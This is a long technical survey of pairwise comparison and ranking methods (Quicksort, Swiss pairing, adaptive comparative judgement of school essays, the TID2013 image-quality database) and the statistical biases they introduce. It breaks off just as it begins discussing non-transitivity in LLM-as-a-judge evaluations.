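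Repeating each comparison and taking the majority answer can reduce the effect of a judge's mistakes. If every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 17 repeats reduce the majority's error rate to 0.26%. Quicksort then orders eight items correctly more than 95% of the time, using about 290 comparisons. Independence and a fixed 20% error rate are both strong assumptions. Repeats don't help if annotators share the same misreading, and under the Bradley-Terry model the error rate for close pairs is near 50%. When the gap between two items' scores is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of repeats needed.

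Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, studied Quicksort under Bradley-Terry noise. They proved favourable guarantees for its ranking under what they call natural assumptions about the items' strengths. They also tested sorting the items repeatedly and using all the comparisons. This strategy performed as well as the leading adaptive methods with far less computation, and much better than random sampling.

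Like Swiss pairing, quicksort compares items whose results so far are similar. But an item that loses to the pivot by bad luck stays in the lower group for the rest of that sort, while a Swiss player can recover from a loss. The first pivot is also compared with every other item, which would be unacceptable in chess but makes no difference to a written answer.

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, take a different approach and do not assume the Bradley-Terry model at all. They define an item's score as its probability of beating a randomly chosen other item. This is well defined even when preferences contain cycles. Their algorithm works as follows:

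1. Compare every undecided item with an opponent picked at random from all the others.
2. Update each item's share of wins and the confidence interval around it.
3. Once the interval shows where an item belongs in the ranking, fix its place and stop making new comparisons for it.
4. Repeat until every item has a place.

The algorithm provably finds the right ranking with any chosen probability, using a number of comparisons that is optimal up to logarithmic factors. If no item is almost certain to beat another, knowing that the Bradley-Terry model holds reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor.

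Random opponents are nearly optimal even though close pairs are more informative. If no win probability exceeds 90%, the information from one comparison lies between 0.09 and 0.25, so choosing better opponents can increase it at most 2.8 times. The theorem holds only up to constant factors of that size, but halving costs would matter a great deal to an annotation team. The algorithm saves comparisons by no longer making them for items whose place is clear, whereas a Swiss tournament gives every item the same number of comparisons.

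The guarantee also helps little with small budgets. For eight items and a 90% chance of a correct ranking, the stopping rule can't place the first item until each has had about 170 comparisons, even if the results are completely consistent.

These results about particular algorithms don't cover the Swiss system as organisers run it, with a small fixed number of rounds, pairing by score and no repeat pairings. In Heckel and colleagues' algorithm, an item's share of wins estimates its score directly because its opponents are random, but in a Swiss tournament winners play winners, which pulls everyone's share of wins towards one half. Butler points out that counting wins in a round robin gives the same ranking as a Bradley-Terry fit. He found no such result for Swiss tournaments, because the opposition is unbalanced and the pairings depend on earlier results, so he used simulation. The case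 for the Swiss system therefore rests on simulations like his and those of Sziklai and colleagues.

### Is chess transitive?

Most of those simulations assume transitive players, and chess is not perfectly transitive. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) describes a class called games of skill, which includes chess and Go, and shows that these games contain extremely long cycles of strategies. It compares their shape to a spinning top, where height represents skill and the width at each height represents how many strategies beat one another in cycles.

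*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) tested this on records of human games by counting cycles of three and by Nash clustering. Nash clustering finds a mixture of strategies that no other strategy beats on average, sets its members aside as a cluster, and repeats the search among the rest. If the game were perfectly transitive, each cluster would have a single member, so large clusters indicate cycles. The researchers found that players find it harder to raise their Elo rating at levels where non-transitivity is high. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, also used human games and found the largest clusters at middle ratings and smaller ones towards the lowest and highest ratings.

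Counts of cycles can mislead because some cycles arise by chance. If three equal players each play the other two once, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. Equal players are most common where the field is most crowded, usually in the middle, so even a transitive game would show many apparent cycles there. Only many games per pair, or a comparison with simulated transitive players, can separate real cycles from luck. Cycles among strategies also don't necessarily produce cycles among people, because one person can use several strategies.

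If the cycles are real, they are most common in the part of the table where Swiss rankings are already weakest. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 70% probability. In a round robin, each has an expected score of one point from these games. If only A and B meet, A's expected score is 0.7 and B's is 0.3, so the pairing creates a difference in rank that has no basis in the preferences.

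Elo ratings can fail even when a game is transitive, meaning that the favourites form a consistent order with no cycles. Elo and Bradley-Terry also require the strength gaps to add up, so that the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that the Elo score misses the transitive part of some very simple transitive games. The paper's alternative system predicted the results of real games significantly better than Elo.

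There is some evidence of a mismatch in chess tournaments too. Csató and Krumer cite a study by Linnemer and Visser in which low-rated players in Swiss events did better against high-rated opponents than the Elo formula predicts. Linnemer and Visser attribute this to self-selection, since low-rated players tend to enter when they know they are stronger than their rating. Errors in the ratings would have a similar effect, because a large rating gap is often partly due to luck.

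When the rating gaps between pairs don't add up, the ranking can depend on which pairs are compared. Suppose that A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 80% of the time. Although A is the favourite in both its games, its expected score in a round robin is 1.10 points and B's is 1.25, so a Bradley-Terry fit to many such round robins ranks B first. If B and C meet less than a quarter as often as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first. A rule that favours close pairs would tend to avoid the lopsided game between B and C, so it could produce a different winner from random pairing, however many comparisons are collected.

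## School essays: adaptive comparative judgement and overstated reliability

School essays have no known true order, unlike the players in a simulated chess tournament. Examiners who rank essays by comparison therefore rely on a reliability statistic calculated from the comparisons themselves. Early trials of adaptive pairing in schools gave very high values, but the pairing method itself produced much of this apparent reliability.

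### Comparing essays instead of marking them

In comparative judgement, teachers or examiners read two pieces of work and say which is better. After each piece has appeared in several pairs, a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into scores, which an exam board can convert into marks. Education researchers often call the Bradley-Terry model a Rasch model. The Rasch model has the same formula, but it gives the chance that a student answers a test question correctly, using the student's ability and the question's difficulty in place of the two pieces' scores.

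The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, explains its appeal for schools. A lenient judge may think two essays are both thorough and a strict judge may think neither is, but they can still agree on which is more thorough. In a small trial in 2006, six researchers compared 20 design portfolios whose ranking was known from an earlier project, and their own ranking correlated with it at 0.89.

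Comparative judgement requires judges to make many comparisons. Alastair Pollitt, who had directed research at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, developed an adaptive version to reduce the number. His software paired pieces of work at random in round 1 and by number of wins in rounds 2 to 4, as in a Swiss tournament. From round 5, it fitted a Bradley-Terry model after every round and looked for pairs about 0.67 apart in estimated strength. The stronger piece in such a pair should win two times in three. These pairs are easier to judge than evenly matched ones and give about 90% as much information.

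In the main trial, 28 judges made about 3,400 comparisons of some 350 portfolios, less than 6% of all possible pairs. Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.95, which is very high for a school exam. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays compared by 23 judges.

### What the reliability statistic measures

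Both figures are values of scale separation reliability, the share of the variance in the estimated scores that supposedly reflects true differences and not estimation error:

reliability = (SD² − MSE) / SD².

SD is the standard deviation of the estimated scores, and MSE is the mean of their squared standard errors.

In Pollitt's trial, the standard deviation was almost 3 and the typical standard error was about 0.67, which gives a reliability of 1 − 0.67²/3² = 0.95. This figure is accurate only if the estimate of the spread is accurate. If the true spread was only half as wide and the standard error was the same, the reliability was 0.80.

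### How adaptive pairing stretches the scale

Suppose all the essays are equally good and every judgement is a coin toss. One essay in 16 will win its first four comparisons by luck. If such an essay then meets 16 random opponents, it wins about 8 of those comparisons, for a total of 12 wins out of 20 against average opposition. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives it a strength of 0.41, where 0 is average.

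Under adaptive pairing, its next 16 opponents are other essays that started luckily. It again wins about 8, because those opponents are really average too. But if the fit puts them at 1.5, the same 12 wins produce an estimated strength of 1.66. Each lucky essay's high estimate raises the estimates of the others, and the unlucky essays lower one another's estimates in the same way. Comparisons between the two groups would show that neither is better, but the pairing rule avoids these comparisons because their outcomes look predictable. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer (2022), in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, likewise argue that adaptive pairing relies on estimates from very few results and then makes contradictory evidence less likely to turn up.

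A rough formula shows how large the effect can be. When win probabilities stay fairly close to one half, the fit gives each essay approximately

strength = 4 × (share of wins − 0.5) + average strength of its opponents.

If the opponents' average strength is a fraction c of the essay's own, this becomes

strength = 4 × (share of wins − 0.5) / (1 − c).

The value of c is close to 0 when opponents are random and much larger when they are of similar standing. The whole scale expands by a factor of 1/(1 − c), but the standard errors don't, because close pairs are the most informative.

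If every judgement is a coin toss and each essay gets n of them, 4 × (share of wins − 0.5) has a variance of 4/n, and the squared standard error is also about 4/n. Random pairing then gives a reliability near 0, which is correct because there are no differences to measure. Adaptive pairing gives a reliability of about 1 − (1 − c)². If c is 0.6, the scale is 2.5 times as wide as under random pairing and the reliability is 0.84.

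Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, found the same thing in simulations, where adaptive pairing could produce reliabilities above 0.8 even when the judgements were random. This is an extreme case, since real examiners don't judge at random, but it means that a reliability above 0.8 from an adaptive study doesn't prove that the judges agreed. Bramley published the full simulations in a Cambridge Assessment report that year.

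Pollitt replied that the simulations did not resemble real assessments, in which essays differ much more in quality. But he took his realistic spread of quality from earlier adaptive studies, and the dispute was about whether those studies had exaggerated it.

### The experiment with GCSE essays

To settle the matter with real judgements, Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello used 150 essays from an English GCSE, an exam that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at 16. Pupils had to write a diary entry or blog about a change of mind, and the essays averaged about 500 words, according to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*. Experienced GCSE examiners judged them in three studies, which Hamilton and Tawn (2024) describe in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*.

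| | Adaptive | All-play-all | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 150 | 20 of the 150 | 150 |
| Judges | 18 | 17 from the adaptive study | 16 others |
| Judgements per essay | 14.4 | 17 | 13.3 |

The adaptive study began with random pairs and moved gradually towards the most informative ones. In the all-play-all study, the researchers planned to compare each essay once with each of the other 19. Each essay received 17 comparisons because one judge dropped out and the researchers excluded another, who had disagreed with colleagues and averaged one second per decision.

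The estimated scores had a standard deviation of 4.65 in the adaptive study and 1.77 in the random one. Combining all the data, about 31 judgements per essay, gave 1.52. An essay one standard deviation above the average should beat an average essay 99% of the time on the adaptive scale, but 82% of the time on the combined scale.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, reported a reliability of 0.97 for the adaptive study, which fell to 0.82 when they used the all-play-all comparisons to correct the scale. The random study had a reliability of 0.70. In their final analysis, the corrected adaptive figure was 0.84 and the random figure was 0.72.

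Even after the correction, the adaptive study had the higher reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with the amount of data, implies that going from 0.72 to 0.84 takes about twice as many judgements. The adaptive study had only 8% more per essay, so at face value adaptive pairing nearly halved the number of judgements needed.

There are two reasons to doubt that. Different examiners judged the two sets, and one group may have been more consistent. The random scores also correlated slightly better than the adaptive scores with the principal examiner's marks, both for the essay being judged and for a different one. If the adaptive scores contained much less error, one would expect them to correlate better with outside marks.

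### Reliability in other studies

In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) recalculated the reliability of 101 judging sessions from the original data. The 19 adaptive sessions had at most 52 comparisons per item and an average reliability of 0.92, while the 32 non-adaptive sessions in the same range averaged 0.85. The sessions differed in subject matter and judges, and part of the gap could be a genuine gain in reliability, so it is only a rough measure of the inflation. Kinnear and colleagues considered the inflation serious enough to exclude the adaptive sessions from the rest of their analysis.

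They found the statistic useful for non-adaptive data. They checked it by splitting the judges into two random groups, fitting a model to each group's comparisons and correlating the two sets of scores. When the reliability calculated from one group was above 0.8, the correlation between the groups was above 0.7 in 32 of 35 cases. They recommend a minimum reliability of 0.8, instead of the usual 0.7, and say ten comparisons per item are generally enough.

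This check is less suitable for an adaptive session, because the results from one group of judges help determine which pairs the other group sees. Two separate panels, each with its own schedule, provide a cleaner test. Kimbell describes one that the software company Digital Assess ran with the International Baccalaureate, an international school-leaving qualification. Two panels ranked the same essays with Pollitt's method. The reported reliability was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. Part of the gap may come from different standards on the two panels rather than a stretched scale. In two earlier mathematics studies with the same software, the panels' rankings correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, close to the reported reliability of about 0.9. The inflation therefore varies by task, so subtracting a standard amount would not correct for it.

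Even with random pairing, the statistic can come out too high when judges have different views of what is good or when the items differ little in quality, as Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) note in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*. Both conditions could easily hold when judges compare several answers by one language model to the same prompt. Based on simulations with random pairs, Crompvoets and colleagues recommend at least 41 comparisons per item. This is much stricter than the advice of Kinnear and colleagues because finding out how good the scores are takes more comparisons than producing good scores, for which ten may be enough.

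High reliability can be even harder to reach on matters of taste. Three of the non-adaptive sessions that Kinnear and colleagues collected had reliabilities below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item. In all three, members of the public had compared food or drink (coffee, ice cream and pizza).

### The software makers' reply

Digital Assess accepted that there was a problem and investigated it. Rangel-Smith and Lynch simulated sessions with 100 items and 40 rounds, varying the spread of quality and the distance between paired items. Kimbell reports that the estimated reliability was too high in the first ten rounds under every setting, and that the bias was worst when pairs were close and the judges inconsistent. But with judges who could discriminate well, adaptive pairing reached a given level of true reliability about ten rounds earlier than random pairing.

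They recommended making the pairing less adaptive by choosing items at least 1.5 to 2.5 units apart, instead of 0.67. They also advised against trusting the reliability figure before round 15 with the smaller distance or round 12 with the larger. RM Education, which later bought the software, adopted these recommendations in its product RM Compare. The company's own account, *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, calls Bramley's criticism vital to improving the method.

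Kimbell discussed the change with Bramley in 2020. Bramley thought a distance of 1.5 was sensible and a realistic standard deviation for the items was 1.9. He agreed that 15 rounds would then remove the bias and that 20 would give a reliability above 0.9. He also asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using, since random pairing gives a trustworthy result with somewhat more judgements. Kimbell answered that adaptivity is a matter of degree, and that a good algorithm can still save some judgements while limiting the bias.

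The remaining savings may be small, judging by the information formula. A pair 1.5 units apart provides 0.15 units of information, compared with an average of about 0.12 for random pairs when the standard deviation is 1.9. A pair 2.5 units apart provides 0.07, less than the random average. Paired items are probably closer in reality than they appear on a stretched scale, so the true values are likely to be somewhat higher. Even so, pairing items far enough apart to protect the reliability figure gives up much of the expected benefit of adaptive pairing.

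No More Marking, which runs the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme because of the concerns about reliability. Others still use the adaptive method. In March 2026 researchers published a study of its use on long university law essays. RM Compare's *What the latest ACJ research means for real‑world assessment* (2026) describes the results as encouraging, though the company has a commercial interest in the method.

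### Swiss tournaments and biased strengths

Hamilton and Tawn think the right response is to keep the close pairs and improve the estimates. They tested the Swiss system with 100 items, 20 rounds and true strengths with a standard deviation of 2. They simulated 1,000 assessments for each of three distributions of strength, once with Swiss and once with random pairing. All four estimation methods they tried overestimated strong items and underestimated weak ones under Swiss pairing, but kept the bias small under random pairing.

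The same set of results gives the same Bradley-Terry estimates whether the pairs were chosen at random or by the Swiss system. The bias arises because Swiss pairing makes misleading sets of results more likely. When two strong items meet, one of them must win, and a win over a strong item implies that the winner is very strong. Many more comparisons would correct the error, but most assessments end too early.

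The usual software does little to prevent it. To keep the estimates of unbeaten items finite, analysts add a penalty that pulls extreme scores inwards. The most common penalty in comparative judgement changes each item's number of wins by

0.3 × (1 − 2 × share of wins).

This formula subtracts 0.24 wins from a strong item that wins 18 of 20 random comparisons. In a Swiss tournament, the same item might win only 12 of 20 because its opponents are also strong, and the formula would then subtract only 0.06. The penalty is therefore much smaller under Swiss pairing, where it is most needed.

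A different penalty did better. It is equivalent to adding a tiny fraction of a win and a loss for each item against every other item, adding up to 0.3 wins and 0.3 losses per item. These imaginary comparisons connect items at opposite ends of the table, which rarely meet in a Swiss tournament. Hamilton and Tawn also tried it on the GCSE data:

| Penalty | SD, adaptive study | SD, random study | SD, all data |
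|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | – | 1.52 |
| Usual penalty | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Imaginary comparisons, total 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Imaginary comparisons, total 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The choice of penalty makes little difference when all the data are used, but in the adaptive study it changes the spread of scores by a factor of three. The stronger penalty brings the adaptive scores into line with those from the combined data but shrinks the random scores too much, so no single setting suits every design.

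Hamilton and Tawn therefore propose estimating the bias by simulation, a technique known as bootstrapping:

1. Estimate the strengths from the real comparisons.
2. Treat these estimates as the truth and simulate new tournaments with the same pairing rule, keeping the real first-round pairs.
3. Estimate the strengths again from each simulated tournament.
4. Calculate how far the new estimates differ on average from the ones in step 1, and subtract that difference from the original estimates.

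With 40 simulated tournaments per correction, the correction removed nearly all the bias under Swiss pairing, for every distribution of strength and every initial penalty. The simulated judges followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so the test doesn't show how well the correction works with careless judges or cyclic preferences. Hamilton and Tawn couldn't apply it to the GCSE essays because it requires the exact pairing rule, and the details of the adaptive algorithm were not available. A team that runs its own Swiss tournament knows the rule, so it needs only computing time to apply the correction.

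Stretching the whole scale evenly leaves the ranking unchanged, and Verhavert and colleagues consider adaptive pairing less of a problem when only the ranking counts. The stretching matters more when someone uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, for example to set grade boundaries or to train a reward model to score one answer twice as far above average as another.

### Comparing new essays with fixed ones

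Pollitt took the idea of adaptive pairing from computerised tests, which choose each question to suit the student's estimated ability. Such tests don't have the same bias because, as Verhavert and colleagues explain, the test makers establish the difficulty of every question beforehand with several hundred students, so one student's lucky answer can't change it. In Pollitt's method, the quality of both essays in every comparison is uncertain.

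Verhavert and colleagues therefore tried Bramley's suggestion of comparing new essays only with essays whose scores were already fixed. In their first study, 15 examiners compared 160 economics essays in random pairs, with 30 judgements per essay and a reliability of 0.91. The researchers then removed 20 essays and treated them as new. Ten of the same examiners compared each one with ten of the remaining 140, and the software always chose essays with scores close to the new essay's current estimate.

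The 20 essays had a standard deviation of 2.15 in the original ranking. Placing them by comparison with the fixed essays raised it by at most 0.12, so the scale barely widened. This depended on good reference scores. When the reference set's reliability was only 0.50, the standard deviation rose by between 0.86 and 1.11. The examiners had seen all the essays before, which may have made them more consistent, but a simulation without that problem confirmed that the method saves comparisons without losing accuracy or widening the scale.

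Building the reference set took about 2,400 judgements here, and the savings come only after that. An exam board can reuse the set for thousands of essays on the same question, but in preference collection each prompt would need its own reference answers. The method therefore suits a few prompts with many answers each, but not 200 prompts with eight answers each.

### Checking against random pairs

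The simplest protection against overstated reliability is to reserve some judgements for randomly chosen pairs and leave them out when fitting the model. The all-play-all study of 20 GCSE essays served this purpose with about 170 judgements, compared with about 1,080 in the adaptive study.

A team can use such pairs to test the scale. It fits the strengths to the adaptive comparisons alone, then runs a logistic regression of the results from the random pairs on the estimated gaps in strength. If the gaps are right, the slope is 1. A slope of 0.4 means the gaps are 2.5 times too large, and multiplying each one by 0.4 makes the predicted win rates realistic. Ordinary estimation error also lowers the slope, so a value below 1 doesn't prove that the pairing rule inflated the gaps, but they need shrinking in either case.

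This doesn't take many comparisons. If the true strengths have a standard deviation of 1.5, then 200 random pairs measure the slope with a standard error of about 14% of its value, which is precise enough to detect a scale one and a half times too wide. The pairs must come from the whole pool, not from within score groups, because the missing evidence is about essays that the adaptive rule avoids pairing with each other.

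## Image quality: the TID2013 database

TID2013 is a public collection of 3,000 distorted images that observers compared using Swiss pairing. Each observer ran a complete tournament alone, whereas the software in the essay studies pooled many examiners' answers to choose the next pairs. *Image database TID2013* (Ponomarenko, Jin and colleagues, 2015) reports more than half a million comparisons by volunteers in five countries, most of them students.

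Engineers use the resulting scores to test programs that predict how good an image looks to people. According to *Tampere Image Database 2013*, the collection's web page, a developer runs the program on every distorted image and calculates how well its output correlates with the human scores. Preference data has a similar use in reward modelling, where prompts correspond to the original images, answers to the distorted versions, and the reward model to the program.

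### Nine rounds for 120 images

The researchers took 25 original images and distorted each in 24 ways, such as blur, noise and compression, at five strengths, making 120 versions of each. In a session, an observer repeatedly saw two versions of the same image with the original below them and chose the version that differed less from the original. Every version took part in nine comparisons. Pairing was random in the first round, partly random in the next few, and Swiss in the rest.

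Nine rounds of 60 pairs make 540 comparisons, which took 17 minutes on average. A round robin would have needed 7,140 comparisons, or almost four hours at the same pace. International guidelines limit a session to 30 minutes to prevent tiredness.

A version's final score is its average number of wins per session, from 0 to 9. *Color Image Database TID2013* reports 985 sessions. Ponomarenko, Ieremeiev and colleagues rejected 14 of these as abnormal, following a standard International Telecommunication Union procedure that screens out observers whose scores often lie far from the average in both directions. The other 971 sessions contain 524,340 comparisons, which gives about 39 sessions for each original image and 350 comparisons for each version.

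### How much the observers agreed

The number of wins for the same version had a variance of 0.69 between sessions. If every answer had been a coin toss, the variance would have been 2.25, so the observers largely agreed. Swiss pairing also reduces the variance, because a version that wins by luck then meets stronger opponents.

With this variance, a single session puts two versions whose average scores differ by one win in the wrong order about one time in five. Averaging 39 sessions reduces the standard error of a score to 0.13 wins, and such mistakes almost disappear. TID2013 therefore shows that ordinary observers can produce precise scores with Swiss pairing when each item gets hundreds of comparisons, but an answer in a preference dataset may get only three. The researchers also had no control group that judged random pairs, so the precision may come mostly from the amount of data.

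More data doesn't remove errors that a whole group of observers shares. Ponomarenko and colleagues compared online sessions with supervised ones using Spearman's correlation, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from -1 to 1. The correlation was 0.934, but random error alone would have given 0.984. Screens and viewing conditions varied more online, which may explain part of the gap.

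Observers disagreed most about the best images. The best automatic predictors had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores over all 3,000 images. When the images were divided into thirds by score, the highest correlation was 0.75 in the worst third, 0.48 in the middle third and 0.47 in the best third, where several predictors had correlations close to zero. Ponomarenko and colleagues suggest that distortions in the best third are often practically invisible, so observers choose at random.

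That can only be part of the explanation. If observers had chosen at random throughout, the best images would have nearly equal scores, but their scores range from 5.25 to about 7. Dividing the images into thirds also narrows the range of scores, which lowers any correlation. In addition, scores for different original images are not on a common scale.

### What win counts leave out

Most TID2013 scores lie between 3 and 6, partly because of the pairing rule. Suppose a session has three random rounds, then six in which each version is compared with others of equal quality and wins half the time. A version that wins all three random comparisons finishes with 6 points, and one that loses all three finishes with 3. The scores would stay in this range even if the versions differed enormously in quality. In practice, the very best and worst versions have too few others of equal quality to be compared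 with, so their scores fall somewhat outside the 3–6 range.

The average score is 4.5 for every original image, because each session divides 540 wins among the image's 120 versions. If the same distortions are more annoying on a face than on a stone wall, the scores can't reflect it. Yet the usual test of a predictor correlates its output with all 3,000 scores at once.

Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk replaced the win counts with a fitted scale in *Psychometric scaling of TID2013 dataset*. They used Thurstone's model, which is nearly the same as Bradley-Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Unlike win counts, both models account for each opponent's strength. A gap of 1 on the fitted scale means that 75% of observers prefer the better image.

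The existing data could not place all the images on a single scale, because nobody had compared versions of different images or entered the original images in the tournaments. Mikhailiuk and colleagues collected 15,000 more comparisons in five experiments, each with ten people. The first experiment compared the original images with their best versions, and the next three mostly compared versions of different images. The fifth tested the 300 pairs on which the fitted scale and the win counts disagreed most.

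On these pairs, the gap in fitted scores correlated at 0.69 with the share of observers who preferred one image, compared with 0.52 for the gap in win counts. When the fitted scores predicted a clear preference and the win counts predicted a tie, observers usually had a clear preference. In the reverse case, the observers' answers matched both predictions about equally well.

This test doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method, because the fitted scale also used the new comparisons between different images. A simulation by Mikhailiuk and colleagues isolates it better, because both methods scored the same answers. The simulation followed the TID2013 procedure, with three random and six Swiss rounds. The fitted scale recovered the true order and distances better for every number of images tested, and its advantage in ranking grew as the number of images increased.

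For 56% of the pairs in the original data, all the observers agreed, mostly because only one had seen the pair. A unanimous result sets no upper limit on the gap between two images, so it can stretch the fitted scale, much as adaptive pairing did with the essays. The random rounds provide some protection. If each session had three, they contributed about 7,000 comparisons per original image, almost as many as a full round robin.

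*From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) compares the fitted scale with ratings from 22 people, who scored 175 of the images from 0 to 100. The ratings and fitted scores had a correlation of 0.92 and were almost linearly related. For a few of the worst images, the fitted scale showed a larger loss of quality than the ratings did. Stretching could be the cause, but the lower limit of 0 may also have kept raters from scoring these images lower.

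Over the whole collection, the fitted scores and the win counts correlated at 0.94. Even so, the choice between them could affect which predictor looks best. A predictor that correlates at 0.85 with the win counts could in principle correlate at anywhere from 0.62 to 0.98 with the fitted scores, and the leading predictors are only a few hundredths apart. Mikhailiuk and colleagues left retesting the predictors for future work, so their study doesn't show whether the order changes.

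Some later research treats the win counts as if they were Bradley-Terry strengths. *Predictive Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (Mohammadi and Ascenso, 2023) puts the counts into the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how often people would prefer one version to another. A difference of one win in nine then becomes a 73% preference, regardless of the opponents.

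### Swiss pairing against information-based selection

Image researchers have since developed methods that choose pairs by expected information, as Glickman and Jensen proposed for chess. *Hybrid-MST* (2018) can select a batch of pairs at once, so that many people can work in parallel. It favours the most informative pairs while ensuring that each batch links all the items. For 20 items, a batch has 19 pairs.

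*Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) introduced a refinement called ASAP. Hybrid-MST estimates how informative a comparison would be by updating only the scores of the two items involved, whereas ASAP recalculates every score from all the answers so far. In simulations with 200 items, ASAP needed 7,065 comparisons to reach a set level of accuracy, and Hybrid-MST needed 10,550.

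The ASAP study also tested Swiss pairing, in simulations with 20 items. Swiss pairing and Quicksort estimated scores less accurately than the information-based methods at all three spreads of quality, but they were not clearly worse at ranking the items. The researchers cited the two methods' poor performance as the reason for leaving them out of the tests on real images and videos, but the simulations don't justify that decision for a team that needs only a ranking.

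The simulated budgets were also large, from 190 to 2,850 comparisons. Even 190 is enough for a full round robin of 20 items. Swiss pairing is meant for much smaller budgets, so the study doesn't settle how the methods compare in a short tournament.

Mohammadi and Ascenso (2023), in *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology*, tested Swiss pairing on real answers. They used one image dataset and one video dataset in which people had compared every pair. Whenever a selection method chose a pair, the program drew one of that pair's recorded answers at random. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model and compared its scores with those from the complete data. They also simulated a set of 16 images and reversed 10% of the answers at random to imitate careless online workers. They ran each method 100 times.

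At low and medium budgets, Swiss pairing ranked the items about as well as random pairing or slightly better. ASAP, Hybrid-MST and another information-based method did better than both. With 10% of the maximum budget, most information-based methods reached correlations above 0.9 with the complete data. For 16 images, that budget is 180 comparisons, or one and a half round robins.

The scoring may have affected the results, because the researchers started every pair with one imaginary win for each side, or 240 imaginary answers for 16 images. These pull the scores closer together, and they outnumber the real answers at the 10% budget. A method that mostly compares similar items gathers little direct evidence to offset the imaginary ties between dissimilar ones. However, the information-based methods also favour similar items, and they still did well.

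A newer simulation is more favourable to Swiss pairing. In *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, Webb and Picinali (2025) simulated listening tests with 8, 16 or 32 sounds and reversed 10 to 40% of the answers at random. With 32 sounds, each Swiss tournament lasted seven rounds before a new one began. They used a Bradley-Terry fit to score the sounds under every pairing method. With at least 16 sounds, the Swiss scores correlated strongly with the true scores. Repeated knockouts did no better than random pairing.

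When answers were very noisy, Swiss pairing and similar methods could even beat Hybrid-MST. Webb and Picinali's example had 32 sounds, with 30% of the answers reversed. They suggest that noise misleads a method that predicts how informative each comparison will be more than one that only looks for similar scores.

Reversed answers also strengthen the case for close pairs over random ones. With a flip rate of f, an item that should win with probability p actually wins with probability q = f + (1 − 2f)p. The Fisher information from one comparison becomes

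(1 − 2f)² × p²(1 − p)² / (q(1 − q)).

| Flip rate | Information, equal items | Information, gap of 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.250 | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 0.160 | 0.045 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.040 | 0.008 | 5.1 |

Noise makes all comparisons less informative, especially lopsided ones. When the favourite loses an easy comparison, the cause is probably a reversed answer, so the result provides little information about the items. But noise also makes close pairs harder to find, so a short tournament may not benefit.

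Webb and Picinali also used sounds that differed widely. They drew the true scores evenly from 0 to 5, and the random variation in how a listener heard each sound had a standard deviation of at most 1. Most random pairs therefore had an obvious winner before any listeners' answers were reversed. This makes random pairing look worse than it would with similar responses from one language model.

### One tournament per observer

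Careless observers can do more damage when a method chooses pairs from everyone's answers. Mohammadi and Ascenso (2024), in *Uncertainty-driven Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Comparison Subjective Assessment*, warn that malicious participants can compromise the selection, and they prefer to choose the pairs before the test begins. TID2013 limited the damage by using each session's answers only for that session's pairings, so the researchers could delete a bad session and remove all its effects. The drawback is that every observer starts again with random rounds.

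Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes the same choice in a project that trained a model to score the beauty of images. Several annotators first shared one Swiss tournament, but the results were inconsistent because their standards differed. Baidu then had each annotator complete a separate tournament on a subset of the images and combined the labels. Annotators also had to pass a test of aesthetic judgment, because Baidu found that training alone did not reliably improve it.

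On 1,000 test images, the trained model's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with the human labels, compared with 0.45 for the best existing model. Baidu also used Swiss tournaments to label the test images, and did not train a second model on random pairs for comparison. The improvement could therefore come from the choice of annotators or the variety of the images rather than the pairing.

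## Ranking language models with AI judges

When language models compete, each match covers hundreds of prompts, and a model's strength is its average performance over them. That average is about as stable as a chess player's strength during one tournament, as long as the model and the prompts stay the same. Swiss pairing should therefore work better for ranking models than for ranking single answers, provided the judge's preferences are close to transitive.

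Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which an AI judge normally compares every model with the same baseline. GPT-4-Turbo judged all pairs of 20 models, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo judged selected groups of three. They had the judge compare each pair of answers four times, twice in each order, and averaged its preferences.

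### Cycles on single prompts

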